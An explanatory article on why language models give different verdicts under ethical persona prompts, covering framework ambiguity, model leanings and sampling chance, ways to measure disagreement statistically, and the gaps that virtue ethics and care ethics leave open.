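# Why language models disagree on ethical judgements under persona prompts

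## What an ethical persona prompt is and how models can disagree under it

An ethical persona prompt tells a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, to judge a case as an adherent of a named ethical framework would. An ethical framework is a general theory of what makes acts right or wrong. The frameworks discussed here are utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. Developers write persona prompts for ethics teaching and simulated ethics committees, and researchers write them to study how models handle moral questions. Two models given the same prompt can return opposite verdicts on the same case. A verdict is a model's final answer (a yes or no, a choice, or a rating), not the reasons it gives for that answer.

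In an invented example, Mira and Joel are friends who work in the same hardware shop. Joel has fallen behind on his rent, and Mira sees him take sixty pounds from the till. Someone gives two models the same care-ethics persona and asks each to answer yes or no to whether Mira should tell the owner. Model A answers yes, because the owner trusts Mira, another colleague may get the blame, and covering for Joel lets his trouble grow. Model B answers no, because Joel is the one in need, he would probably lose his job, and Mira can help him put the money back. The models disagree, though both answers sound like care ethics.

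### The prompt, the forced choice and the draw

Most applications built on a language model begin each conversation with a system prompt, which is text that the user never sees. It sets the model's role and the rules for the rest of the conversation. An ethical persona usually goes in the system prompt, and the case the model must judge comes in the user's message.

Some personas are very short. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tells the model that it is a scholar of moral philosophy specializing in the named framework and asks for rigorous reasoning grounded in it, but doesn't explain what the framework says. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote a paragraph for each of the five frameworks. Each paragraph states the test that the judge should apply and rules out considerations from rival theories, so the utilitarian persona may not use duties, virtues, relationships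 or contracts as primary reasons. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, went further and gave each persona a structured file with a core principle, typical questions, decision criteria and a list of "forbidden moves".

The details above are framework detail, meaning rules for judging. A prompt can also include biographical detail, meaning facts about an imagined person. For example, the care-ethics agent in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for classroom discussion, is a social-welfare student who has volunteered in the community. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) describes its judges by age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality traits. Persona complexity is how much detail of either kind a prompt contains.

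Many studies also force a choice. Lee and colleagues tell their personas to answer exactly "yes" or "no" and forbid them to refuse, abstain or hedge. A practical reason for this is that models tend to qualify their answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which looked at older models, found that their disclaimers often delayed a choice but rarely prevented one when the prompt demanded a decision. Forced answers are easy to count, but they lose information, because a model that barely leans towards yes gives the same answer as one that leans heavily towards it. In Mira's case, the format excludes the advice many people would give, which is to talk to Joel first. The five-point scale in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* allows a middle position, but its verdicts are harder to compare with a plain yes or no.

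A model's answer also depends on sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws from those probabilities rather than retrieving a stored answer. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most likely continuation, and higher values give less likely ones a better chance. Lee and colleagues ran their personas at zero, while Zohny used 0.7. Under a forced choice, it therefore helps to think of a model's position on a case as a probability of answering yes, say 70%, and of each run as a single draw.

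"Disagreement" could mean two things here. Between-model disagreement is the part of the spread in verdicts that comes from models having different answer probabilities for the same prompt. Run-to-run variation is the difference among one model's answers when it is given exactly the same prompt repeatedly.

### What a judge looks at under each framework

Lee and colleagues used Jeremy Bentham's classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being and the least suffering across everyone it affects, counting each person equally. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes as the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right.

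A Kantian deontologist looks at the rule behind the act, which Kant called its maxim. The act is wrong if nobody could will that maxim as a universal law, or if the act treats a person merely as a means. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) gives the standard example of a strict deontologist who holds that lying is wrong even when the truth does harm.

Aristotelian virtue ethics focuses on the person rather than the act. The judge asks what someone with courage, temperance, justice and practical wisdom would do, and what character the act expresses. Such a person tells the truth because honesty is part of being virtuous, regardless of the rules or the results.

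The care ethicist starts from relationships. In Nel Noddings's version, the basic unit is the relation between a carer and the person cared for. The judge considers the particular people involved, who depends on whom, and the needs of the vulnerable before abstract or distant concerns. Zohny's care persona focuses on who is most vulnerable and how a decision will affect trust.

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, is about what people can justify to each other. The judge considers everyone affected, both those who would be worse off if the action is taken and those who would be worse off if it isn't. The right choice is the one whose grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

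### Three explanations of the split over Joel

One explanation is framework ambiguity, which means that the framework as stated in the prompt is compatible with more than one verdict on the case. Suppose both models had the care-ethics persona of Lee and colleagues, which directs attention to concrete relationships and puts the vulnerable first. Joel is Mira's friend and is short of money, but Mira also has a relationship with the owner, and the colleague who might take the blame is vulnerable too. The prompt does not rank these people. On this reading, both models followed the instruction correctly, and two human care ethicists given only that prompt might well disagree in the same way.

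A framework as stated in a one-paragraph prompt may leave open a point that a book-length theory settles, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating their personas as authoritative versions of the traditions. Adherents of each framework also disagree on some points, and even a careful prompt writer would have no consensus to report on those points.

The other main explanation is that the models themselves differ. Each model has a default leaning, the moral tendency it shows when nobody assigns it a persona. Each also has a steerability, which is how far a persona moves its verdicts from that leaning. Model B may shift a long way under the care-ethics instruction, while Model A may favour reporting wrongdoers by default and barely shift, giving its usual verdict in the language of trust and vulnerability.

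*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, without ethical personas, on a similar dilemma, in which a witness must decide whether to report a crime. It varied the crime (fraud, burglary or assault), its severity, and the witness's closeness to the culprit, from stranger to family member. When asked whether reporting was right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90%. So a model unaffected by its persona would probably tell Mira to report Joel. But the experiment did not test how far a care-ethics instruction would change any of the six models' answers.

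The third possibility is that the split comes from chance or from wording. If both models have the same 60% probability of answering yes about Joel and each is asked once, they will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although there is no difference between them to explain. In those cases, an observer with only one answer from each would see one model that favours reporting and one that favours loyalty.

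Wording can cause a similar problem if the two models received slightly different questions, or if one of them reacts strongly to a detail of phrasing. Mira's case, for example, can be presented in two ways. In the first, she has done nothing yet, and the question is whether she should report Joel. In the second, she has written a message to the owner that will be sent tomorrow morning, and the question is whether she should cancel it. A model that bases its answers on the outcome should say yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues built 218 pairs of this kind from contested dilemmas and gave them to thirteen models without personas. The models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the pairs, depending on the model. If Model B is like the worst of these, its "no" may reflect a tendency to favour leaving things as they are and have little to do with Joel.

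Naming the framework in the prompt may not solve this. Nokhiz and colleagues asked three small open models several differently framed questions about the same scenario under one framework, and found that the answers logically contradicted each other at rates of up to 78%. Part of this inconsistency may be a fair response to different questions, because the framings also brought out slightly different moral tensions. Similarly, in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, one model, o3-mini, answered that it is right to report a best friend's burglary but that people do not do so. These answers are compatible, because the first is about what is right and the second is about how people behave. A careless prompt-writer can still confuse the two questions, for instance by asking what a caring friend *would* do when they mean to ask what Mira *should* do.

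All three explanations can apply at once, and how much each contributes can vary from case to case. Telling them apart requires repeated runs, several models and deliberate changes to the prompt, so a pair of answers like those about Joel is not enough.

### What depends on the answer

Each cause of disagreement calls for a different remedy. If the framework is ambiguous, someone has to decide the disputed point and rewrite the prompt, since switching models only replaces one guess with another. If the models themselves differ, the verdict depends on which model is used, so a hospital that changes its software supplier may unintentionally change its ethical advice. If the spread is mostly chance, a single answer deserves little weight, and it is more honest to report how often the model says yes.

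This matters most directly to people who use AI systems for moral advice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, calls these systems artificial moral advisors and says that people facing ethical dilemmas already use them. It argues that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so it makes little sense to grade a model against one correct verdict. On this view, a good advisor should let users steer it within reasonable bounds. An ethical persona prompt tries to do this steering. Yet of the 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that the survey covers, 52 compared models with some reference answer and only 13 tested steerability, each with its own method.

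Simulated ethics panels depend on personas even more heavily, since a panel is only worth convening if its members hold different views. In Zohny's system, ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), six personas make opening statements and rebuttals, then vote by secret ballot. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's plain-language account, recommends the approach to hospital boards and policy teams that want to stress-test a decision. Zohny tested it on a case in which an English health system had 32 ventilators for 58 patients and four possible rules for allocating them.

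Zohny ran two debates, each between six personas. Both included a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate. The first also had a care ethicist and a Catholic bioethicist, and the second had a Kantian deontologist and a legal arbiter instead. Both panels voted four to two for ranking patients by prognosis and breaking ties with a lottery weighted towards people from deprived areas and health-service staff. The care ethicist in the first debate supported this rule because it protects the bond between patient, family and care team, while the deontologist in the second rejected it because weighting the lottery denies people equal respect.

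The consequentialist changed its vote between the two debates. In the first, it backed reassessing patients every 48 hours and moving ventilators to those with better odds, which it estimated would save six to nine more lives than a fixed allocation. In the second, with the same persona file and scenario, it also counted the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff, and voted for the lottery rule. Zohny attributes the change to the new participants, especially the legal arbiter. That is plausible, but he ran each debate only once, at a temperature that allows answers to vary, so chance may have contributed. The persona's instruction to maximize aggregate well-being is also ambiguous about how far to follow a decision's effects, which may have contributed too.

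ADEPT offers no evidence about differences between models because it used a single model, OpenAI's o3, for every persona. Zohny acknowledges that the lottery rule could have won twice because of an inclination in o3 that didn't come from the persona files. The apparent agreement between care ethicists and lawyers may therefore reflect one model's preference for uncontroversial compromises, and a board would have to run the same panels on other models to find out.

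## How to tell the sources of disagreement apart

Asking several models the same question many times provides enough data to separate chance from lasting differences between the models with a little algebra. Finding out why the models differ takes further experiments with changed prompts or human judges.

### Splitting the disagreement rate

Take one case, such as whether Mira should tell the owner about Joel, and one prompt. Let pₘ be the probability that model m answers yes, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over all the models in the study. Pick a model at random and record one answer. Then put that model back in the pool, pick again and record a second answer. Each answer has a probability p̄ of being yes, and the draws are independent. They conflict if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way round:

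total disagreement = p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Some of this would remain even if both answers always came from the same model. Two runs of model m conflict at a rate of 2pₘ(1 − pₘ), and run-to-run variation is the average of that rate over the models. Written out, the average is 2p̄ − 2 × mean(pₘ²). The variance of a set of numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so mean(pₘ²) = p̄² + Var(pₘ). Substituting this gives

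mean of 2pₘ(1 − pₘ) = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2Var(pₘ)

and therefore

total disagreement = mean of 2pₘ(1 − pₘ) + 2Var(pₘ)

The last term is between-model disagreement. It is zero when every model has the same probability of answering yes, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Here are three cases with four models each:

| Probabilities of yes | Total | Run-to-run variation | Between-model disagreement |
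|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

In the first row, two runs of the same model conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Every probability lies 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and the between-model term is twice that, 0.32. The second row has the same total, but the models are identical, so all of the disagreement comes from chance.

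The third row shows what would happen if the framework in the first row's prompt were clarified and the two models at 0.1 moved to 0.8 while the others stayed put. Between-model disagreement almost disappears. Run-to-run variation rises from 0.18 to 0.25, because a model at 0.8 answers less consistently across runs than one at 0.1. A researcher who tracked only the total would see it halve, but would miss that nearly all the remaining disagreement comes from chance variation between runs.

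Most studies never pair a model with itself. With M models, leaving out these pairs multiplies the between-model term by M/(M − 1), so the first row's disagreement becomes 0.18 + 0.43 = 0.61.

Researchers have to estimate the probabilities, usually by repeating the prompt, and too few repeats exaggerate the differences between models. If four models each have a 0.5 probability of answering yes, ten runs of each might produce four, five, five and seven yeses. Putting such frequencies into the formula gives a between-model disagreement of just under 0.04 on average, although the true value is zero. With one run each, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the run-to-run term is always zero and the whole spread looks like a difference between models.

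Some providers let users read the probabilities directly. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked 15 models to rate moral questions from 0 to 5 and repeated each question ten times. For some OpenAI models, they also read the probability that the answer would begin with each digit. This works when the rating comes first. If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can lead to different verdicts in different runs, and the probability at the final step reflects only the reasoning in that run.

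Temperature also affects how much models appear to disagree. Costa and colleagues found that ratings became much less stable as the temperature rose. At zero, a model that gives "yes" a 51% probability always says yes, and one that gives it 49% always says no. Two models of each kind would show a total of 0.50 with no run-to-run variation, and the two pairs would appear to disagree firmly even though they are nearly identical. A split between models in a study run at zero, such as that of Lee and colleagues, could reflect a difference this small.

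### What agreement coefficients measure

Many papers report a coefficient of agreement instead of a disagreement rate. Cohen's kappa, for two judges, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its usual proportion of yeses but gave them without regard to the case. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

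Suppose two models agree on 82 of 100 dilemmas. If each answers yes to half of them, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. If each answers yes to 90 of them, chance agreement is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa is 0. In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), kappa was low for this reason even though a human and a language model both gave test material high marks. The paper sensibly also reports the plain agreement rate and the average gap between ratings.

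Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works for any number of judges, even if some answers are missing. On a rating scale, it can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Neither coefficient identifies the source of a disagreement, because two runs of the same model can also disagree. If a model has a 90% chance of answering yes on half of the dilemmas and a 10% chance on the other half, two runs will agree on about 82% of the dilemmas, for a kappa of about 0.64. A kappa between two models therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the kappa between two runs of each model.

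### Varying every factor at once

The same approach works for ratings, where researchers divide the variance of the scores by source. The most informative design is a crossed one, in which every model judges every dilemma several times under every wording of every framework. With four models, five frameworks, three wordings, 20 dilemmas and ten repetitions, this produces 12,000 answers. The wordings need to match across frameworks, for example with a one-line, a one-paragraph and a structured version of each.

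A main effect is the difference one factor makes when averaged over all the others. An interaction is a difference that depends on a particular combination of factors.

| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Dilemma | Some acts get harsher ratings from every model under every framework |
| Model | One model is stricter than the others across the board |
| Framework | One persona, say the Kantian, is stricter in every model |
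| Wording | One version of the prompts produces stricter ratings everywhere |
| Framework × dilemma | Personas differ by case, as when the Kantian is stricter about lies and the care ethicist about neglect; this is what personas are for |
| Model × dilemma | A model has a leaning on some subject, such as theft, that survives every persona |
| Model × framework | Models that agree as Kantians come apart as care ethicists, because they read care ethics differently or follow it to different degrees |
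| Model × wording | One model reacts to phrasing that leaves the others unmoved |
| Model × framework × dilemma | Models split over what one framework implies for one case, as they do over Joel |
| Repetition | The same model gives different ratings to exactly the same prompt |

Framework ambiguity is most likely to show up in the interaction between model, framework and dilemma, which is also the component easiest to confuse with chance. Suppose that, based on its other ratings, we expect Model A to give reporting Joel a 2 out of 5 under the care persona, and it gives a 4. The extra two points could reflect how Model A reads care ethics in this case, or chance. With one answer per cell (one combination of model, framework, wording and dilemma), we see only the sum of the two. If the next nine answers are also 4s, the extra points come from Model A's reading, but if they scatter around 2,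 the first answer was due to chance.

This limits any study that collects one answer per cell, including a well-known kind of trolley-problem experiment. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how changes to a question affect models' accuracy, used one run for each version of each question. It treats its estimate of the effect of prompts as an upper bound because some of the measured difference may be run-to-run variation.

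It also matters whether models differ by a constant amount or case by case. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same calls on qualities such as integrity. On average, differences between the calls explained 34.4% of the variance. Another 33.4% came from some providers' models scoring consistently higher than others, which a researcher could correct by subtracting each model's average score. The remaining 32.2% came from models scoring particular calls differently, which this correction would not remove. The analysis did not separate out run-to-run variation, so the 32.2% includes any that occurred.

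Such percentages don't transfer from one task to another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that sampling explained 10.56% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, but 33.70% in their fluency. Prompts explained 36.43% of the variance in originality and only 4.22% in fluency. A split measured on creative writing is a poor guide to ethical verdicts, and even one measured on trolley problems may not apply well to Joel.

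### A published example with a large residual

Yost and colleagues had language models play fictional police officers, each with a detailed life story and a type such as "Tough Cop". The officers faced workplace scenarios with six possible actions, each tied to a personality trait. In the published breakdown, persona accounts for 3.75% of the variance, scenario for 38.93%, and the residual for 57.32%.

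The 3.75% may understate how much personas matter, because it is a main effect and measures only how far a persona shifts answers in the same direction across all scenarios. Suppose a utilitarian persona says yes to ten dilemmas and no to another ten, while a Kantian persona gives the opposite answer every time. They disagree on all 20 dilemmas, yet their averages are identical, so the main effect is zero. The disagreement is in the interaction between persona and dilemma. Yost and colleagues did not fit that interaction, so it went into the residual, and they rightly call 3.75% a conservative lower bound.

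Some of the residual is also chance, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much. The researchers collected five answers for each combination of officer and scenario, then kept only the most common one. Ties occurred in 5.3% of the 150,000 combinations, which they take as evidence that the residual isn't random noise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five answers split between two actions can never tie. A model that chose between two of the six actions by tossing a coin would therefore have a tie rate of zero. The researchers could have separated the interaction from chance if they had kept all five answers in the analysis.

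The shares are also hard to take literally. The six actions have no natural order, but the researchers coded them from 0 to 5, and the variance figures appear to rest on those codes. If so, numbering the actions differently would change the percentages. The study offers a useful lesson in method, but it does not estimate how much models disagree with each other, because the breakdown did not include model as a factor.

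### How a model's leaning fills a gap in the framework

Even a perfect crossed design wouldn't neatly separate the effect of ambiguous frameworks from the effect of differences between models. Suppose the care persona doesn't specify whose needs come first. Model A leans towards reporting theft and resolves the question in the owner's favour, while Model B leans towards loyalty and resolves it in Joel's. A clearer prompt would end the disagreement, and so would using two models with the same leaning. The disagreement depends on both the ambiguity and the difference in leanings, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each one caused.

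Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found a similar pattern in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that each involved a conflict between two values, and the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to principles that conflict or allow several readings. The models also had characteristic priorities. For example, Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, while Gemini emphasized emotional depth.

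OpenAI's specification shapes its models during training, whereas an ethical persona is given in the prompt, so the parallel is loose. A closer match is a test in which three models from different companies received the full specification and judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than oversights.

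They also describe a case in which the models agreed even though two principles in the specification conflicted. One calls for factual accuracy, and the other calls for presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, perhaps because they had similar training.

A steady answer does not prove that a framework is clear. If Model A answers yes about Joel in 100 runs out of 100, its run-to-run variation is close to zero, but care ethics may still leave the question open. The model may settle it the same way every time.

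### The clarification test

The most direct test of framework ambiguity is to spell out what the framework requires on the disputed point and check whether the models then disagree less. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to factual questions in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, to find out whether a model was unsure because it lacked knowledge or because the question was vague. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" has no definite answer until someone names the country. They generated several clarifications of each question, put each clarified version to the same model, and compared the answers.

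They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. If Y is the answer and C the clarification, then

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and they attribute it to ambiguity. The second is the uncertainty that remains after clarifying. Suppose a yes/no question has two equally likely clarifications. If the model always says yes under one and always no under the other, all of the uncertainty, one bit, is due to ambiguity (1 = 1 + 0). If it is evenly split under both, clarifying removes none of the uncertainty (1 = 0 + 1). The equation has the same structure as the split of the disagreement rate, with clarifications in place of models.

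Hou and colleagues tested this method on an older model, GPT-3.5, using questions that a dataset had already labelled as ambiguous or clear. In pairs with one question of each kind, the ambiguous question got the higher ambiguity score 71.7% of the time, versus 50% for guessing and about 55% for the rival methods in their main comparison. The figure rose to 89.8% when they used the dataset's own clarifications instead of ones written by a model. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the clarification addresses what is actually unclear.

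Hou and colleagues varied the clarification within one model. To explain a disagreement between models, a researcher gives several models the same clarification, then gives them all an opposing clarification. For Joel's case, the first version of the care persona might add that the judge prioritises whoever has the most to lose. The second might add that the judge never protects one relationship by deceiving someone in another. Neither mentions theft or reporting, but the first favours keeping quiet and the second favours telling the owner.

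If ambiguity caused the split, the models should agree with each other under each version, with opposite verdicts in the two versions. If the models follow the persona to different degrees, a model that barely responds to it will give its usual answer both times. If the split was only chance, there was little real disagreement between the models to begin with, so neither version can reduce it much.

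If the added sentence reduces disagreement, it may have filled a gap in the framework, or it may have got a model to comply by making the instruction more forceful. A useful control is a third version that repeats the original principle more emphatically without adding anything to it. If that reduces disagreement just as much, the framework was clear enough and the models weren't following it.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) came closest to running this test on ethical rules in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked five open models whether real chatbot responses complied with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the responses. The models tended to read rules broadly, but how strongly they did so varied between models and between rules.

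He and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to tell all five models how to read a rule, for example narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The benefit was uneven, though, and only a few of the instructions helped with a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

In the other, they rewrote rules. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the average entropy of the judgements from 0.413 to 0.033. But these judgements came from a single model applying twelve different reading strategies, so the figure does not directly measure disagreement between models.

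The rewriting also shows that clarifying a rule can change what it requires. One rule originally required responses to discourage and oppose torture and slavery, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule, since it opposes nothing, but clearly satisfies the new one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial shift in the versions the researchers selected. Even so, part of the gain in consistency may come from having an easier rule to apply. Clarifying an ethical framework carries the same risk, because care ethicists may no longer recognize a version of care ethics that has been clarified enough to produce agreement.

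### Controls, rewordings and human judges

In a no-persona control, each model judges the same cases with no framework assigned. Its answers show the default leaning needed to measure steerability. Costa and colleagues included such a control and asked every question ten times, as they did with their personas. If Model A recommends reporting Joel 95% of the time without a persona and 93% of the time as a care ethicist, the persona has barely changed its recommendations.

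But that result has two possible explanations. Model A may be ignoring the persona, or it may be following the persona and falling back on its own leaning where care ethics gives no answer. Researchers can separate these by testing cases that care ethics clearly settles, such as whether a nurse should abandon a frightened patient to finish paperwork that could wait. If the model answers as a care ethicist should, even where its default answer was different, it can follow the persona, and its unchanged verdict on Joel then points to a gap in the framework. If it keeps its default answer in those cases, the problem is steerability.

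Testing the models on several wordings of the same framework shows whether their disagreement depends on wording. If it does, the verdicts will change with the wording, probably more in some models than in others. If the models differ in a lasting way, the gap between them should appear under every wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which studied cultural values, measured run-to-run variation separately from the effect of wording. It ran each model with ten random seeds on one prompt, then with 30 variants of the prompt at temperature zero. When a model gave fewer than two valid answers, for instance by refusing, the study recorded its run-to-run variation as undefined. A zero would have made refusal look like perfect consistency.

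For this to work, the versions must mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning constant, among other things. A paraphrase that adds "put the most vulnerable person first" fails that standard because it changes the framework, so it belongs in a clarification test. The paper also explains that averaging over more repetitions and wordings shrinks the error each contributes, but the difference between two particular models remains.

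In the remaining test, philosophers trained in care ethics would read the same persona prompt and the same case, then say which verdict the framework supports or that it leaves the case open. If they split, or mostly say the case is open, the framework is ambiguous on that case regardless of how the models answer. If they agree on a verdict and the models don't, the models are the more likely source of the disagreement.

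Expert philosophers may draw on more of the tradition than the prompt contains. Asking them separately what the prompt implies and what the tradition implies would show whether a fuller prompt could settle Joel's case. They should also say what they themselves think Mira ought to do, because people, like models, fill gaps with their own leanings.

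## What each ethical framework leaves undecided

The right way to repair an ambiguous persona depends on why the framework leaves the case open. Joel's case can illustrate four common reasons.

| Kind of gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a term has no sharp boundary | "Vulnerable" may or may not cover a man who is behind on his rent | A definition or a threshold |
| Rival versions: people hold different theories under one name | Some care ethicists give much more weight than others to people they already know | Naming the version |
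| Internal conflict: one theory supplies reasons on both sides | Honesty favours telling the owner, and kindness favours silence | A ranking, if the theory permits one |
| Missing facts: the verdict depends on something the case omits | Nobody knows whether the owner would sack Joel | More detail in the case |

Some gaps come from facts missing from the case, not from the framework, so a longer persona will not fill them. The other gaps are harder to tell apart, because a prompt writer who adds a ranking may think they are clarifying a theory when they are choosing one version of it.

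### Virtue ethics and the guidance objection

*Virtue Theory and Abortion* (Hursthouse, 1991) sets out virtue ethics in three steps. An act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would do it in the circumstances. A virtuous agent is someone who has and exercises the virtues, and a virtue is a character trait that human beings need in order to flourish. In 1999 Hursthouse changed the first step to what a virtuous agent would *characteristically* do. *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action* (Kawall, 2014) explains that the added word excludes lapses by a virtuous person who is exhausted or drugged.

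Critics object that virtue ethics gives too little guidance. Robert Louden argued in 1984 that it is often hard to work out what an ideal person would do, and that even such a person sometimes acts out of character. An ideal person's explanation of how they knew what to do might not help anyone else. The objection seems to apply to persona prompts too, since a model can only follow "do what a virtuous person would do" if it already has a good idea of what such a person would do.

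Hursthouse replied that each virtue yields an instruction, such as "act honestly", and each vice yields a prohibition, such as "do not act cruelly". She later called these v-rules. Mira can ask whether keeping quiet would be dishonest or cowardly, and whether reporting Joel would be disloyal, without having to imagine Socrates working in a hardware shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) adds that we have far more words for vices than for virtues, and that much of the useful guidance comes from avoiding what is, for example, tactless, feckless or grudging.

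The v-rules can conflict, however. In one of Hursthouse's examples, telling your brother that his wife is unfaithful would be honest and loyal, but saying nothing would be kinder. She points out that deontologists' rules conflict too. She also thinks many of these conflicts are only apparent. Someone who hides a painful truth out of kindness may have misunderstood kindness, because being spared some truths does people no good. Seeing this takes practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the good judgement that people develop through experience. Hursthouse does not regard the need for practical wisdom as a defect. She argues that acting well is difficult, and that it would be implausible to demand a theory that any reasonably clever adolescent could apply.

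This is a good defence of the theory, but it does not help much with writing a persona. A prompt can contain the v-rules but not the judgement needed to apply them. The model has to rely on its training to determine what counts as cruel or disloyal, so two models with different training may apply the same word differently.

### When two virtuous people choose differently

Even perfect judgement would not always produce a single answer. In a footnote, Hursthouse imagines two virtuous women who face the same choice in the same circumstances. One takes her father off life support and the other does not, and Hursthouse says both act rightly. On her view, two virtue personas can choose differently without either making a mistake.

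Hursthouse adds the condition that neither woman thinks the other has acted wrongly. Researchers could test for this by asking each persona whether the opposite choice would be wrong. If both say no, the split is the kind she allows. If one persona disconnects the machine and the other calls that wrong, at least one of them has made a mistake by her standards. A study that records only the choice cannot distinguish these two situations.

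Judgements can also split over the meaning of "right". Kawall notes that consequentialists and deontologists usually use the word for acts that are obligatory or permissible, whereas Hursthouse more often uses it for acts that deserve praise. Christine Swanton, who defines a virtuous act as one that achieves the aim of a virtue, describes several possible standards for a right act: it could be the best act available, one that is good enough, or one that is not vicious overall. If Mira gives Joel a week to return the money before she tells the owner, and this is decent but not the best thing she could do, she acts rightly by the two looser standards but not by the strictest.

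Virtue ethicists also disagree about motives. Michael Slote judges an act by the motives its agent actually had, so a man who rescues a drowning child for the reward does not act rightly. Linda Zagzebski asks whether a virtuously motivated person would do that sort of thing, so on her account the man can do the right thing for the wrong reason. A persona prompt that specifies only "virtue ethics" is consistent with either verdict.

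Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, which leave even a virtuous person's life damaged. Van Zyl's *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* discusses a politician who must decide whether to have a prisoner tortured to find hidden bombs. If a virtuous person would give the order, Hursthouse can call the decision right but not the act, because the act is too terrible. Van Zyl replies that such a person has acted well, however much sorrow follows. The two could therefore agree on what the politician should do but disagree on whether the torture was right.

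### Whose needs count in care ethics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* classifies care ethics as a branch of virtue ethics, one that challenges an exclusive focus on justice and autonomy. Virginia Held rejected that classification because she thought care ethics evaluates relations between people rather than the character of individuals. She also disagreed with Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, two other leading care ethicists, on points that can change an ethical judgement.

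| | Whose needs count | Near and distant people | Place of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noddings, *Caring* (1984) | Those of people we meet and who can respond to our care | Direct relationships come first | Small, since she distrusts general principles |
| Held, *The Ethics of Care* (2006) | Those of people in our care, and more widely of anyone we could come to care about | Close ties matter greatly, but caring relations can extend across the world | Takes priority in matters such as law, within a wider network of care |
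| Tronto, *Moral Boundaries* (1993) | Those of everyone who needs care, including people whom the powerful overlook | Favouring those nearest to us is a danger to guard against | Necessary for deciding which needs come first |

In 1984 Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people to whom she was already obligated. She treated a stranger at the door differently, because that person can respond. Her later work gave a larger role to concern for distant people and treated it as a basis for justice, but she still regarded direct care as more fundamental. Even a prompt that specifies Noddings's version of care ethics can therefore leave it unclear whether her earlier or later view applies.

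The three readings lead to different answers in this invented case. Ana runs a public day centre for people with dementia and has one free place. She could give it to Ruth, a neighbour she visits every week, or to a stranger across town who needs it more. Should she give it to Ruth?

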